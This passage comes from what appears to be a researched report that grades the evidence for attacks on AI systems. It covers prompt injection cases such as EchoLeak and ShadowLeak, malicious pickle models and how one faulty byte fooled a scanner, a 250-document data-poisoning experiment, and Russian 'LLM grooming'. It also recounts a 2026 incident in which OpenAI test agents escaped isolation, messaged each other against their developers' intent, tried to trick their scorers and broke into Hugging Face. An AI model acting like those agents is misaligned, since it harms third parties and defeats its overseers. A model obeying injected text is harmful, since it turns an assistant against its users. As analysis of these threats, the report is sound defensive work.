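David C's article is guidance, and its main example, a CV with a hidden instruction, is invented. David C writes that prompt injection attacks are "regularly reported" in systems that use generative AI, but does not distinguish between reports by researchers and reports of crimes. David C also cites the security organisation OWASP, which ranks prompt injection first among the attacks that developers of such systems should consider. Developers can use that ranking to set priorities, but it is not a count of incidents.

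Much of the advice follows from the view that some attacks will get through. David C recommends safeguards in ordinary program code that restrict what the system can do, whatever the model produces. An online exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista produced a simple rule that a model reading a person's text should have only that person's privileges. A stranger who emails the company has no right to open its files, so an assistant reading that email should not be able to open them either.

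This rule would have stopped EchoLeak at the second stage, when Copilot put the external email and internal documents into the same prompt. It would also have made Copilot less useful, because an employee could no longer ask whether a supplier's emailed offer fits the department's budget. Answering that requires both the email and internal documents, and companies buy office assistants largely for such questions. David C accepts this loss and writes that if an organisation cannot tolerate the remaining risk, the task may not be a good one for a language model.

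Reddy and Gujral are more optimistic about separating instructions from external text inside the prompt. They propose wrapping external text in markers and instructing the model never to obey anything between them, and they believe a hard separation could have blocked EchoLeak. David C's objection applies here, because the markers are more text for the model to interpret and an attacker can try to override the instruction to respect them. Marking probably reduces successful attacks, but it doesn't create the barrier that a parameterised query does.

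BSI gives its version of the advice in *Risiken (generativer) KI*, 2026 slides that Petra Alef and Andrea Ibisch of its AI security unit prepared for an event of the Deutscher Landkreistag, the association of German counties. The slides are also guidance and describe no real incident. Alef and Ibisch illustrate the attack with a made-up example in which a county uses a language model to check whether building applications comply with the building code. An applicant adds a line saying that there is nothing to check and that the county must approve the application immediately, and the model approves it.

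The slides list three conditions for the most serious consequences under the heading "lethal trifecta", a term Willison also used about EchoLeak. The system must have access to sensitive information, read material from untrusted sources, and have some channel to the outside world. Copilot met all three because it could read internal files, it processed email from strangers, and the program that displayed its answers loaded images from the internet. Removing any one condition prevents the theft.

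The trifecta is a good test for data theft, but it misses attacks like the one in the building application. No data leave the county's system, and the applicant needs no outside channel to profit. A model that makes decisions can cause harm with only untrusted text and the authority to act on it. Alef and Ibisch cover this separately by asking what the system is allowed to do. In another of their examples, a county considers letting an AI agent make bank transfers based on submitted documents, but rejects the idea because the risk of a wrong payment is unacceptable. It still uses the model to highlight relevant passages, which an employee then reads.

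The table lists what the agencies have written about prompt injection, by type of document.

| Document | Type | What it contains on prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| ANSSI's guide of 2024 | Guidance | A warning about the indirect form, with references to research |
| NCSC assessment, May 2025 | Threat report | A statement that the technique can give attackers access to wider systems |
| ENISA's report of 2025, by Boutemeur and colleagues | Threat report | The Copilot flaw, described as remote code execution |
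| David C, December 2025 | Guidance | An argument that nobody may ever fully fix it, and advice on limiting the damage |
| ANSSI's synthesis of February 2026 | Threat report | No mention by name in the pages on attacks against AI systems |
| BSI slides for the Deutscher Landkreistag, 2026 | Guidance | An invented example, the conditions for serious harm, and countermeasures |

The fullest explanations are all in the guidance. Of the three threat reports, only ENISA's cites a specific product flaw, and it misclassifies it.

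### Whether real attackers have used it

EchoLeak is at level two of the four levels of evidence because researchers found the flaw in a deployed product and nobody is known to have exploited it. The US cybersecurity agency CISA recorded its exploitation status as "none" on 14 June 2025, three days after the disclosure.

Attackers had little opportunity to exploit the flaw, because they would have had to discover the same attack chain independently before Microsoft closed it in May 2025. The lack of recorded exploitation is good news about this one flaw and a credit to the researchers who reported it privately, but it does not show that attackers lack interest in prompt injection.

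The GCVE entry includes a score from EPSS, an automated system that estimates the chance that someone will exploit a flaw within the next 30 days. On 16 November 2026 EPSS put that chance at about 7%, higher than for 94% of the flaws it scores. This is a statistical estimate and does not come from observed attacks on Copilot. The actual chance should be practically nil, because Microsoft had repaired its servers 18 months earlier and there are no unpatched copies of Copilot to attack.

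A second case, the ShadowLeak attack, supports the same level. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes how researchers targeted ChatGPT's Deep Research function while it was connected to a Gmail account. They sent an email with instructions hidden from human readers. The research agent searched the inbox for sensitive data and then visited a web address that carried the data to the researchers. The attack worked every time in repeated tests. Two assistants from different companies thus had the same kind of weakness, which fits David C's view that the cause lies in language models generally. But these were controlled tests, so they do not show that criminals have tried the attack.

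Counts of real cases are much rarer than demonstrations. Marchal and colleagues recorded no prompt injection outside research and testing, but their cases end in March 2024, when office assistants that could read a mailbox were still new. In June 2025, Gruss told Fortune that most organisations were still only experimenting with AI agents and were "super afraid" of them. This limited adoption left attackers with fewer worthwhile targets, but the number grows as more companies connect assistants to their files.

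Evidence of attempts alone would not put prompt injection at level three. Hidden instructions on a live website, for example, show that someone wanted an AI system to read them, but that person might be a thief, a researcher, a prankster or a shop owner hoping for a better product recommendation. Finding the instructions also does not show that any assistant followed them or that the attacker gained anything.

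The European threat reports in the table describe no such theft. Neither does the executive summary of ENISA's 2026 edition, although that edition covers the months when both attacks became public. In December 2025, NCSC specialist David C still described a wave of breaches as something to prevent, citing SQL injection as a precedent. Those attacks peaked around 2010, after websites had come to depend on databases without protecting them, and safer methods became standard only after a decade of break-ins. David C fears that "a similar wave of breaches may follow" as companies build generative AI into most of their applications.

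### Attacks that leave few traces

These attacks could be happening without anyone counting them. An employee hit by EchoLeak would have noticed at most a broken image in one of Copilot's answers. The company's network records would have shown a connection to a Microsoft service, one of thousands an office makes each day. The attack needed no stolen password or unfamiliar login, because Copilot used the employee's own access rights. ShadowLeak was even less visible to the victim's company. The agent sent the data from the provider's servers, so the theft might not have appeared at all in the records of the user's browser or the company's devices.

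Microsoft would hold most of the evidence of any EchoLeak attacks, and it was probably the only party that could look for them across all its customers. Its assurance is therefore the best evidence available, but it is hard to check because outsiders cannot repeat the search.

ENISA's way of collecting incidents makes such gaps more likely. Both of its latest editions rely mainly on open sources, so they are unlikely to include a theft that nobody discovers or publishes. Boutemeur and colleagues note that ransomware and DDoS attacks come to light quickly, often because the attackers boast about them, while reports on espionage campaigns appear between six months and more than four years later. Quietly reading a company's documents through its assistant is more like espionage than extortion, so a theft in the summer of 2025 might not become public until 2029.

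Some prompt injection cases could also be recorded as phishing. About 73% of the phishing incidents in the 2025 edition have an unknown outcome. If an analyst found a suspicious email written for an AI assistant and never learned what came of it, the incident would probably be counted as phishing. There is no evidence that this has happened, but ENISA's categories would not reveal it.

These attacks still leave some traces. The malicious email stays in the mailbox unless somebody deletes it, and once researchers have published a technique, a provider knows what to search for. Attackers also rarely succeed at the first attempt. David C expects them to need practice against a particular system, which would produce failed requests that an alert company could notice. Investigators do eventually find quiet attacks, and espionage made up 7.2% of the incidents in ENISA's 2025 edition and 5.9% in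 the next. If thefts by prompt injection had been common in Europe since 2025, a few would probably have surfaced by now, though a small number of careful ones could easily have gone unnoticed.

David C advises organisations to log enough to recognise suspicious activity, potentially including everything the model reads and writes and every tool it uses. These logs would themselves be sensitive, since they would contain much of the confidential material an attacker wants. But without any logs, a company may be unable to tell that its assistant leaked its documents, even after they turn up elsewhere.

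## Malicious models on public hubs, and the 2026 break-in at Hugging Face

EchoLeak was a flaw in an assistant that companies were already using. Attackers can also strike earlier, when a developer downloads a model from a public hub to build on. Researchers have found malicious models on Hugging Face that run hidden code when loaded. ENISA and ANSSI both mention such models but describe them differently. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing also broke into Hugging Face's own servers.

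### Why loading a model can run code

A trained model consists mostly of numbers, which cannot do anything by themselves. The danger comes from how some files store them. Python's pickle format can save almost any Python object, including complicated ones that Python has to rebuild step by step. A pickle file therefore contains a series of instructions, which Python carries out as it reads the file. One type of instruction calls a function, which a normal model file might use to turn a long row of numbers back into a table. An attacker can use the same instruction to run system commands with the same access as the person who loaded the file.

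PyTorch, a widely used toolkit for building models, saves them as compressed pickle files. *Data Scientists Targeted by Malicious Hugging Face ML Models with Silent Backdoor*, a February 2024 post by JFrog, a company that sells tools for managing software packages, explains that models made with the Keras toolkit can also run code when loaded. JFrog considers PyTorch and Keras models the riskiest on Hugging Face because both are popular and the techniques for abusing them are public.

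Hugging Face developed the safetensors format to solve this problem by leaving out such instructions. The format does not protect against backdoors in a model's weights. Verma and Patel's *Exploiting Trust in Open-Source AI* describes these backdoors as nearly invisible to tools that inspect code.

For a while, the move to safetensors also gave attackers a new way to tamper with models. Hugging Face ran a service that converted older models to the format, and a bot proposed the converted version to the model's owner. According to *Some Models Pose Security Risk*, an article on deeplearning.ai, researchers showed that an attacker could misuse the service to send changes that replaced any model whose owner trusted the bot. This would have been worse than uploading a malicious file under an unknown name, because users would have received the file from someone they already trusted.

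### How malicious files get past the scanner

Hugging Face scans uploaded pickle files and labels suspicious ones "unsafe", but generally leaves them available for download. According to the security company ReversingLabs, Hugging Face saw three options: ban pickle, do nothing, or allow it with safeguards. It chose the safeguards. A ban would have cut developers off from many existing models.

The scanner, called Picklescan, flags any file that calls a function on its list of dangerous functions. It misses dangerous functions that are not on the list, and researchers at the security company Checkmarx found several. Python has a huge number of functions, and programmers add new ones every day, so the list is never complete.

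In January 2025, ReversingLabs found two models on Hugging Face that the scanner had not flagged. Each contained a reverse shell, a program that connects from the victim's computer to the attacker's and waits for commands. Their maker had compressed the files in the 7z format instead of PyTorch's usual ZIP, which is probably why the scanner missed them. The pickle instructions in the files also broke off with an error shortly after the malicious part.

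ReversingLabs tested whether such an error could fool the scanner. Its researchers made a harmless pickle file that wrote a short text file to the disk, and Picklescan correctly warned about it. They then inserted one faulty byte just before the end of the pickle file. Picklescan now reported an error but gave no warning about dangerous functions. When the researchers loaded the faulty file, Python also stopped with an error, but only after writing the text file.

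Picklescan checked that the whole file was valid before looking for dangerous functions. Python, however, executes each instruction as it reaches it, so instructions at the beginning of a file have already run by the time Python reaches an error at the end. Hugging Face removed the two models within 24 hours of ReversingLabs' report and changed Picklescan to detect threats in broken files.

ReversingLabs thought both models looked like a proof of concept and named no victims. The 7z compression stopped PyTorch's normal loading function from opening them, so a victim would have had to unpack them some other way. But the gap in the scanner was real, which puts this case at level two of the four levels of evidence.

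### How many malicious models there are

JFrog scanned new models on Hugging Face several times a day and by February 2024 had found about 100 with what it called real, harmful payloads, a figure it said excluded false positives. But JFrog writes in the same post that most "malicious" payloads come from researchers, or people seeking rewards for finding flaws, who are trying to show that they can run code. Some payloads only open the calculator on the user's computer. The figure of 100 therefore counts models that could do harm, and it is unclear how many of the people behind them intended any.

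The model that worried JFrog most contained a working reverse shell. It connected to an address belonging to a South Korean research network, which suggests that a researcher may have made the model. A closely related model carried a notice not to download it. JFrog let a decoy computer with fake passwords connect to one of the attackers' servers to see what the attacker would do. No commands arrived, and the connection ended after a day. The operator may have recognised the trap, lost interest or never planned to attack anyone.

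JFrog suspected that another model from the same account had harmed several users, because they had reported it as dangerous. Hugging Face blocked the model after these complaints. But a user can also report a file without loading it, after reading its code or seeing a warning.

Any such count depends heavily on the scanner. JFrog later added its own scanner to Hugging Face, which cut false positives by 96%, according to a summary of Cohen's *JFrog and Hugging Face Join Forces to Expose Malicious ML Models*. A sharp fall in the number of flagged models could therefore mean only that the scanner had improved. JFrog and ReversingLabs sell protection against malicious models, so they benefit when the number looks large, but they publish enough detail for others to check individual files.

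### Model files hidden in Python packages

A clearer case of criminal intent appeared on PyPI, the public index from which Python programmers download software packages. On 19 May 2025, somebody published three packages there that posed as tools for using the AI services of Aliyun, Alibaba's cloud business. ReversingLabs found that they contained no such tools. Two included a PyTorch model file with an infostealer, a program that collects information and sends it to the attacker. A short script in the package automatically loaded the model, which ran the infostealer.

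The program collected the user's name, the computer's network address and the contents of a settings file for Git, a tool programmers use to track changes to their code. It also looked for the name of the user's organisation in the settings of AliMeeting, a video-conferencing program popular in China. ReversingLabs concluded that the attacker was probably targeting developers in China. JFrog's *Malicious AI Models Hit PyPI* describes the same campaign and adds that the stolen data went to storage on Alibaba's own cloud, where the traffic would have looked less suspicious.

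The packages stayed online for less than 24 hours and had about 1,600 downloads, ReversingLabs estimates. Security companies and mirror sites download new packages automatically, so not every download means a victim. Neither company names anyone whose data the attacker stole. The GCVE (2025) entry for one of the packages classifies the campaign as clearly malicious but rates the theft of such basic data as a limited risk.

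The attacker could have put the infostealer in an ordinary script instead of a model file, because anyone who installs and uses a malicious package is already running the attacker's code. ReversingLabs thinks the attacker hid it in a model file because security tools had only just begun to look inside them. The attack did not require an AI system to be running on the victim's computer.

| Find | Number | What the code did | Known victims | Level of evidence |
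|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, to February 2024 (JFrog) | About 100 models | Ranged from opening a calculator to a reverse shell | None confirmed; user complaints about one model | Mostly one; possibly three for a few |
| Hugging Face, January 2025 (ReversingLabs) | Two models | Reverse shell | None named | Two |
| PyPI, May 2025 (ReversingLabs, JFrog) | Three packages, two with model files | Stole basic data about the user and computer | None named; probably aimed at China | Three |

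### "Observed" at ENISA, "can" at ANSSI

In their 2025 report for ENISA, Boutemeur and colleagues say they "observed" the targeting of the AI supply chain, with poisoned hosted models and PyPI "reportedly used" to distribute packages containing malware. Their only source is ReversingLabs' post on the Aliyun packages. The post supports the claim that such an attack took place, and "reportedly" is fair because the finding comes from a private company.

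However, the ENISA sentence conflates two separate cases. The models from January were hosted on Hugging Face but distributed no packages. The model files from May were inside packages on PyPI, not on a model hub. "Poisoned" here means hidden code, not tampered training data. The report covers threats to the EU, but the attacker described in its one source was probably interested in China.

ANSSI is more cautious. It writes in its 2026 synthesis that openly available code-generation models "peuvent" ("can") be malicious or compromised, and can run code that installs a backdoor on the user's computer. It adds that such attacks "could" amount to a new form of supply chain attack, but does not claim that any have happened.

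ANSSI's source is the JFrog post, and "can" is the right word because researchers may have made many of the models in it. But ANSSI changes two details. It describes the models as specialised in generating code, which JFrog does not. It also says that the backdoor is installed "dès leur téléchargement" (as soon as they are downloaded), whereas JFrog explains that the code runs when the model is loaded. Developers often download and load a model with a single command, so for them the difference is small. It matters to a company that first downloads models to an isolated store and checks them there, because by JFrog's account the company can still catch a malicious file before loading it.

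The two agencies therefore do not really disagree about the threat. They chose different verbs because they relied on different sources. ANSSI's synthesis covers 2025, but on this point it relies on a post from early 2024. The Aliyun packages had been public knowledge for more than eight months when the synthesis came out, and they would have justified a firmer verb than "can".

### The break-in at Hugging Face

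In most of these cases, an attacker uploads a malicious file and waits for someone to open it. An attacker who controlled the hub itself could do far more, such as replace models that thousands of developers already use. On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face announced a break-in (*Security incident disclosure*, 2026).

The intruder had uploaded a malicious dataset, and Hugging Face's servers ran code hidden in it during processing. The technical details differ from those of pickle attacks, but in both cases software opens a stranger's file and executes part of it. From those servers, the intruder collected passwords and other credentials and moved through several internal systems over a weekend. Hugging Face could tell from the speed and number of the actions that an autonomous AI system was carrying them out, but did not know whose it was or which model it used.

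OpenAI said on 21 July that the agents were its own. According to its technical report, it had been testing how well its models could find and exploit security flaws. It had turned off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities, and had isolated the agents from the internet. The agents could still get software packages through an internal store, and they exploited a previously unknown flaw in it to reach the internet. They then broke into Hugging Face using flaws in its systems and credentials that its users had left publicly exposed. An internal research model did most of this, and GPT-5.6 Sol also took part. OpenAI calls the agents' actions unintended.

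The package store was Artifactory, a JFrog product that the company had recommended in its 2024 post for blocking malicious models before they reach developers. OpenAI ran its own copy, and JFrog has since worked with OpenAI on patches. Still, the case shows that a tool for protecting the supply chain is also part of that chain.

OpenAI missed several warnings. On 27 June a monitoring tool reported suspicious activity, and the staff on duty linked it to the security tests but saw no need to stop them. In early July the agents overloaded the package store until it failed. OpenAI took the store offline, fixed the problems it had found and resumed the tests on 7 July, but the agents were on the internet again by 9 July.

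Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* summarises Hugging Face's timeline, which lists about 17,600 actions over four and a half days, including two and a half days inside Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face cut off access on 13 July. OpenAI did not connect its agents with the break-in until 20 July, after an alert about something else the agents had done on OpenAI's own network.

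Three outside researchers from METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, worked on OpenAI's premises to study the agents' behaviour. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents found a way to exchange messages, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. About 700 of them joined the attack. Many had received impossible test tasks and looked for ways to trick the program that scored them.

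The accounts differ slightly on the agents' motive. OpenAI writes that the agents expected to find models, data and solutions for their tasks at Hugging Face. Wijk and colleagues think the agents mainly wanted to learn how the scoring worked, not to steal the answers. Wijk's team had access to about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning, which is strong evidence, but this was too much to read in six days, so they left much of the analysis to AI tools they describe as often unreliable.

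### What the agents reached, and whether they altered any models

In its first announcement, Hugging Face mentioned a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. OpenAI later gave a more extensive account. The agents ran code on 41 of the server processes that handle datasets and gained full control of at least one production machine. They obtained administrator-level access to a connected group of servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They also took users' private data, including a 731-megabyte file from one user's account, and copied some private material into public datasets.

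Hugging Face found no evidence that anyone had tampered with the public models, datasets or Spaces (small applications that users host on the site). It made a stronger claim about its own software, saying it had verified that its published packages and container images (ready-to-run bundles of software) were clean. The difference is reasonable because a company can compare its own packages with known good copies, but can't easily do the same for files that a vast number of other people own and constantly change.

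The agents came close to a supply-chain attack. They changed code in one of Hugging Face's private repositories and proposed merging it, but nobody accepted the change, and it never reached a product. Some of the user credentials they had found also allowed changes to those users' pages. Inside OpenAI, they replaced a trusted container image in the package store with their own, so anyone requesting the original could have received theirs. OpenAI found no sign that any other test had run the replacement.

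The break-in was an attack on AI as well as an attack with AI, because a model hub is part of the AI supply chain. It also confirms the warning about hosting infrastructure in the 2025 joint risk analysis. The evidence is unusually good, since the victim, the company responsible and outside researchers have all published accounts. The break-in is clearly at level three if OpenAI's agents count as "real attackers". Whether it reaches level four depends on how European one considers Hugging Face, which has French founders and a Paris office but is headquartered in New York.

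### The European Commission's questions

ENISA's latest *Threat Landscape*, ANSSI's synthesis and CERT-EU's report cover periods that ended before July 2026, so none of them includes the break-in. The European Commission has taken it up as a regulatory matter. Since August 2026, its AI Office has had the power to enforce the rules for general-purpose models in the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI.

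Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technological sovereignty, said at a summit in Dublin that the EU AI Office had sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information, as Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) first reported on 14 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which summarises the Euronews report, the requests cover security, external evaluation and how the companies monitor the use of their models. They concern the Hugging Face break-in and a separate incident in which an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office considered them insufficient.

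Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act covers such incidents. The Act excludes research, testing and development on a model before its developer puts it on the market. The model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release, so the exclusion could apply to it. The exclusion is harder to argue for GPT-5.6, which is on the market, although the version in the tests ran with reduced safeguards. The exclusion makes sense for experiments that stay inside a laboratory, but it is much harder to justify when a model being tested takes private files from another company's servers.

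Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open proceedings against both companies as early as that month (Newpost, *Bloomberg*, 2026). Two days later, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the Commission was still assessing their answers. Fines could reach 3% of a company's annual sales.

These investigations could also produce better evidence about attacks on AI, because the AI Office, unlike ENISA, can demand information. But its task is to establish whether two companies obeyed the law, and it may keep much of what it learns confidential.

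### An intruder that fits none of the usual categories

ANSSI writes that the kinds of attacker likely to target AI systems seem similar to those that attack ordinary computer systems. ENISA's 2025 report has separate chapters on cybercrime, state-aligned groups, foreign information manipulation and hacktivism. OpenAI's agents fit none of these four categories, because nobody was trying to make money, spy for a government, spread propaganda or make a political point. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, said the company strongly believed that OpenAI had "no malicious intent", according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

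ANSSI's definition of cybersecurity, which covers only deliberate, malicious acts, is awkward to apply to the break-in. No person decided to attack Hugging Face, so one could argue that it was an accident and not a matter for a threat report. But the agents looked for passwords, exploited flaws and kept going for days, and Wijk and colleagues found that they joined in despite recognising that the attack was outside their assigned tasks. The people defending the servers also had to treat it like any other intrusion, by finding the intruder, shutting it out and replacing the stolen credentials.

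The category matters more for forecasts and prevention. Agencies study who carries out attacks to judge what will happen next. Arrests or sanctions may deter criminals and states, but they would do little about an AI developer whose tests get out of control. Fines, liability and better isolation of test systems are more likely to work in that case. Counting the break-in as cybercrime would overstate what criminals have shown they can do, but leaving it out would hide one of the most serious known attacks on a model hub.

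A workable solution would be to record such cases as intrusions and add a separate category for unintended ones. ENISA's 2020 catalogue already had a heading for accidental damage, though it was almost certainly not written with this kind of damage in mind. The category would need to allow for uncertainty, because the victim often cannot tell whether an intrusion was intended. For five days after Hugging Face's announcement, the public had good reason to suspect a criminal group or a state, and Hugging Face speculated that the attacker was using a jailbroken commercial model or an unrestricted open one. If OpenAI had not noticed the later activity on its own network, the break-in might still be attributed to an unknown attacker.

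## Poisoned training data and manipulated chatbot answers

Tampering with training data is harder to detect than code hidden in a model file, because it changes only the model's weights, and nobody can easily find a lie or a secret command by inspecting billions of numbers.

People use "poisoning" to mean two things. Data poisoning proper changes how the finished model behaves, often only when the input contains a particular word or phrase. The other is flooding the web with falsehoods that chatbots then repeat. These falsehoods can reach a chatbot in two ways. A developer may collect the pages as training data, in which case the model keeps whatever it learned from them until the developer retrains it. Or the chatbot may find the pages in a live web search while answering a question, which leaves the model unchanged, and the problem ends once the search stops returning those pages. In ANSSI's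 division of an AI system's life into stages, live search belongs to querying rather than training.

### The 250-document experiment

Researchers studying poisoning used to assume that the attacker controlled a fixed percentage of the training data, such as 0.1%. Larger models train on more data, so under this assumption an attack gets harder as models grow.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested the assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. The team came mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, the AI company Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. They trained half of the models on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a common rule of thumb, and the other half, which were all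 of the two smaller sizes, on either half or twice that amount. They inserted 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random points in the training data.

Each poisoned document contained up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, then a fixed string of characters that served as the trigger, then several hundred randomly chosen tokens. The attack was meant to make a model write normally until the trigger appeared and then produce gibberish. To test this, the researchers had the models continue ordinary passages with and without the trigger and measured the perplexity of the output, which is roughly how unpredictable the text is. They counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50.

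The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents, but 250 were enough to raise perplexity by more than 200 in models of every size tested. The largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this made hardly any difference.

The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contain 420,000 tokens. That is a tiny share of the training data:

| | Smallest model | Largest model |
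|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 600 million | 13 billion |
| Training data, at 20 tokens per parameter | 12 billion tokens | 260 billion tokens |
| Share taken up by 250 poisoned documents | 0.0035% | 0.00016% |
| The same share as a ratio | 1 token in about 29,000 | 1 token in about 620,000 |
| Documents an attacker would need for a 0.1% share | About 7,000 | About 155,000 |

Larger models learn more from each example, which may be why the extra clean text did not weaken the attack. Souly and colleagues conclude that poisoning gets easier as models grow, because attackers have more places to plant documents in a bigger dataset but need about the same number of them.

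### What an attacker would still have to do

A model that outputs nonsense after a string hardly anyone types is a nuisance at most. The researchers chose this effect because they could measure it right after the first stage of training. Anthropic limits the finding to simple backdoors that trigger "low-stakes behaviors".

The team also tested a more harmful attack during fine-tuning, a later stage in which developers train an existing model on a much smaller set of examples. They trained Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-3.5 Turbo to answer dangerous requests when a trigger was present and to refuse them otherwise. Again, the number of poisoned examples mattered far more than their share of the data. With Llama, this held even when the total rose from 1,000 examples to 100,000. But an attacker would need access to the fine-tuning data, which developers assemble themselves or buy from contractors. Souly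 and colleagues suggest that an attacker could infiltrate a contractor, but say researchers know less about how practical this would be.

Planting text on the public web looks easier. Souly and colleagues cite a 2023 estimate that an attacker could tamper with up to 6.5% of the text on Wikipedia, which would be about 0.27% of a typical public training set. That is well over a thousand times the share that was enough to poison their largest model. The planted documents would still have to get past the developer's filters, and pages of random characters are an obvious target for those.

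The backdoor would also have to survive the further training that turns a raw model into a chatbot. Souly and colleagues did not test this for their gibberish attack, and earlier studies had conflicting results. In a separate experiment, they trained a model to switch from English to German at a trigger, and further training on clean text slowly weakened this effect. They say they have not demonstrated a complete attack. Their largest model was also far smaller than those behind today's leading chatbots. All of this is level-one evidence.

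### ANSSI's "no incident" statement

ANSSI's February 2026 synthesis contains the clearest European statement on whether anyone has poisoned training data outside a laboratory. ANSSI writes that no incident had come to its attention "jusqu'à présent" (so far), but that there is a risk of a malicious actor manipulating the training data of a generative AI system, which could lead to altered data and the sabotage of operational systems. For this it cites a classification of attacks by NIST, the US standards agency, rather than an actual case.

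ANSSI's statement has no geographical limit, unlike its other "none known" statement, which concerns only AI-assisted attacks on French targets. However, it covers only generative AI, because the synthesis deals with nothing else. It therefore leaves out other poisoning of training data, such as a fraudster slowly teaching a bank's fraud detector to accept certain payments.

ANSSI then discusses false content on the web separately from attack campaigns ("Exceptées des campagnes d'attaques", or "attack campaigns aside"). It writes that the growing amount of misleading AI-generated content could pollute chatbots' training data and help spread false information. One of its sources is a March 2025 article about disinformation aimed at AI tools, so ANSSI knew of reports of such campaigns when it wrote that it knew of no incident, and apparently did not count them as incidents.

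The next sentence of the synthesis describes the 250-document experiment. ANSSI reports the number correctly and uses the conditional, as it does for other people's findings, but it doesn't mention that the poisoning made the models produce gibberish. Because the previous sentence is about false information, readers could conclude that 250 false articles are enough to make a chatbot give false answers.

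The experiment does not show that. The trigger was a string that presumably appeared almost nowhere else in the training data, so the model learned what comes after it almost entirely from the poisoned documents. If the training data includes a false story about a French election, the model also learns from everything else in the data about French elections. The number of false articles needed probably depends on how much accurate material there is, and could be far higher than 250 for a well-covered subject or lower than 250 for an obscure one.

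ANSSI also says it has seen models with restrictions or censorship built in from the start, though it notes that the subject is outside its remit. It cites press reports about the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek and Elon Musk's Grok. The developers made these choices themselves, so neither case involves an attacker poisoning someone else's model.

### "Model poisoning techniques" in ENISA's summary

ENISA's 2025 report appears to contradict ANSSI. In its executive summary, Boutemeur and colleagues list "model poisoning techniques" among the things that make adversaries more effective. If the phrase refers to corrupted training data, that statement would be level three evidence of something ANSSI had never come across.

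Several passages in the body of the report could be what the summary refers to:

- **Poisoned hosted models.** The passage on AI mentions these, but they are the model files with hidden code.
- **Retrained models.** The same passage mentions criminal chatbots such as WormGPT, which it calls "jailbroken or retrained (diverted)". These do make criminals more effective, so they fit the summary's wording best. But a criminal who retrains a model for personal use has not poisoned anyone's model.
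- **Proofs of concept.** Boutemeur and colleagues note that researchers have found ways to subvert AI models. Their source, the study by Marchal and colleagues, recorded no poisoning by criminals.
- **Disinformation.** The chapter on foreign information manipulation covers a Russian network that others accuse of targeting chatbots, but it does not mention chatbots or training data.

None of these supports the phrase "model poisoning" in its usual sense. The report's lexicon explains "quishing" and "moonlighting" but has no entry for poisoning, and its recommendations do not cover protecting training data. Someone probably shortened "poisoned hosted models" to "model poisoning", which changed the meaning. The phrase should not count as evidence of a real attack, so the poisoning of training data stays at level one.

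### The Pravda network

By contrast, a real and very active publisher is flooding the web. In February 2024 VIGINUM, the French government agency that deals with foreign digital interference, exposed a network of 193 websites that pushed pro-Kremlin stories across Europe. VIGINUM called it Portal Kombat, but others call it the Pravda network because many of its addresses contain "pravda", the Russian word for "truth". According to Riddle, an online journal about Russia, the operator is TigerWeb, a company in Crimea whose head, Yevgeny Shevchenko, once worked for the firm that maintains the regional government's websites.

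Sites in the Russia-linked Pravda network mostly repackage material from elsewhere. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) describes hundreds of sites that rely heavily on machine translation and have targeted more than 80 countries and regions. The network published 3.6 million articles in 2024, or nearly 10,000 a day.

The European External Action Service (EEAS), the EU's diplomatic service, wrote the 2025 report's chapter on information manipulation with ENISA. The chapter covers 86 operations against EU bodies and the public institutions of member states, and the Portal Kombat sites amplified content in 19 of them. During the Romanian elections, for example, Russia's foreign intelligence service accused the president of the European Commission of pressing Romania to arrest a far-right politician. Russian and Belarusian state media and the Portal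 Kombat network spread the accusation. The 19 cases don't measure the network's share of disinformation in Europe, because the EEAS looked only at activity with suspected Russian links and the report warns against drawing general trends from the sample.

In February 2025 the American Sunlight Project, a US non-profit, concluded that the network's main goal was probably to influence AI rather than human readers, as the exiled Russian news outlet Meduza (2025) reported. People now call this "LLM grooming". On EUvsDisinfo, its website for countering Russian disinformation, the EEAS states as fact that the Kremlin is engaged in it, a much stronger claim than it made in the chapter it wrote with ENISA.

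John Mark Dougan, an American fugitive who makes propaganda in Moscow, gave some evidence of intent in January 2025, when he told a conference of Russian officials that by pushing Russian narratives "we can actually change worldwide AI". His remark shows that the idea was circulating among people close to the Russian state, but not that TigerWeb acted on it or that the tactic works.

### How often chatbots repeat the network's claims

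The most quoted figure, 33%, comes from a test of ten leading chatbots by NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation. Sadeghi and Blachez (2025) reported the test in *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools*. NewsGuard put 15 false claims spread by the Moscow-based network to each chatbot in three ways. According to the German broadcaster DW, the first version asked neutrally whether the claim was correct, the second assumed it was true, and the third imitated someone trying to get the chatbot to repeat it.

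Militarnyi's *Russia ‘Infected’ Chatbots with Propaganda* describes a test of ten chatbots on 15 false claims, each in three versions, for a total of 450 cases. The chatbots repeated the false claim in 33.55% of cases (151), refuted it in 48.22% (217) and gave no answer in 18.22% (82). Seven of the ten also cited articles from the network as sources.

The result is worrying, but an ordinary user who asks about the war in Ukraine would probably get a false claim much less than a third of the time. All 15 claims came from the network, and two of the three versions pushed the chatbot towards the wrong answer.

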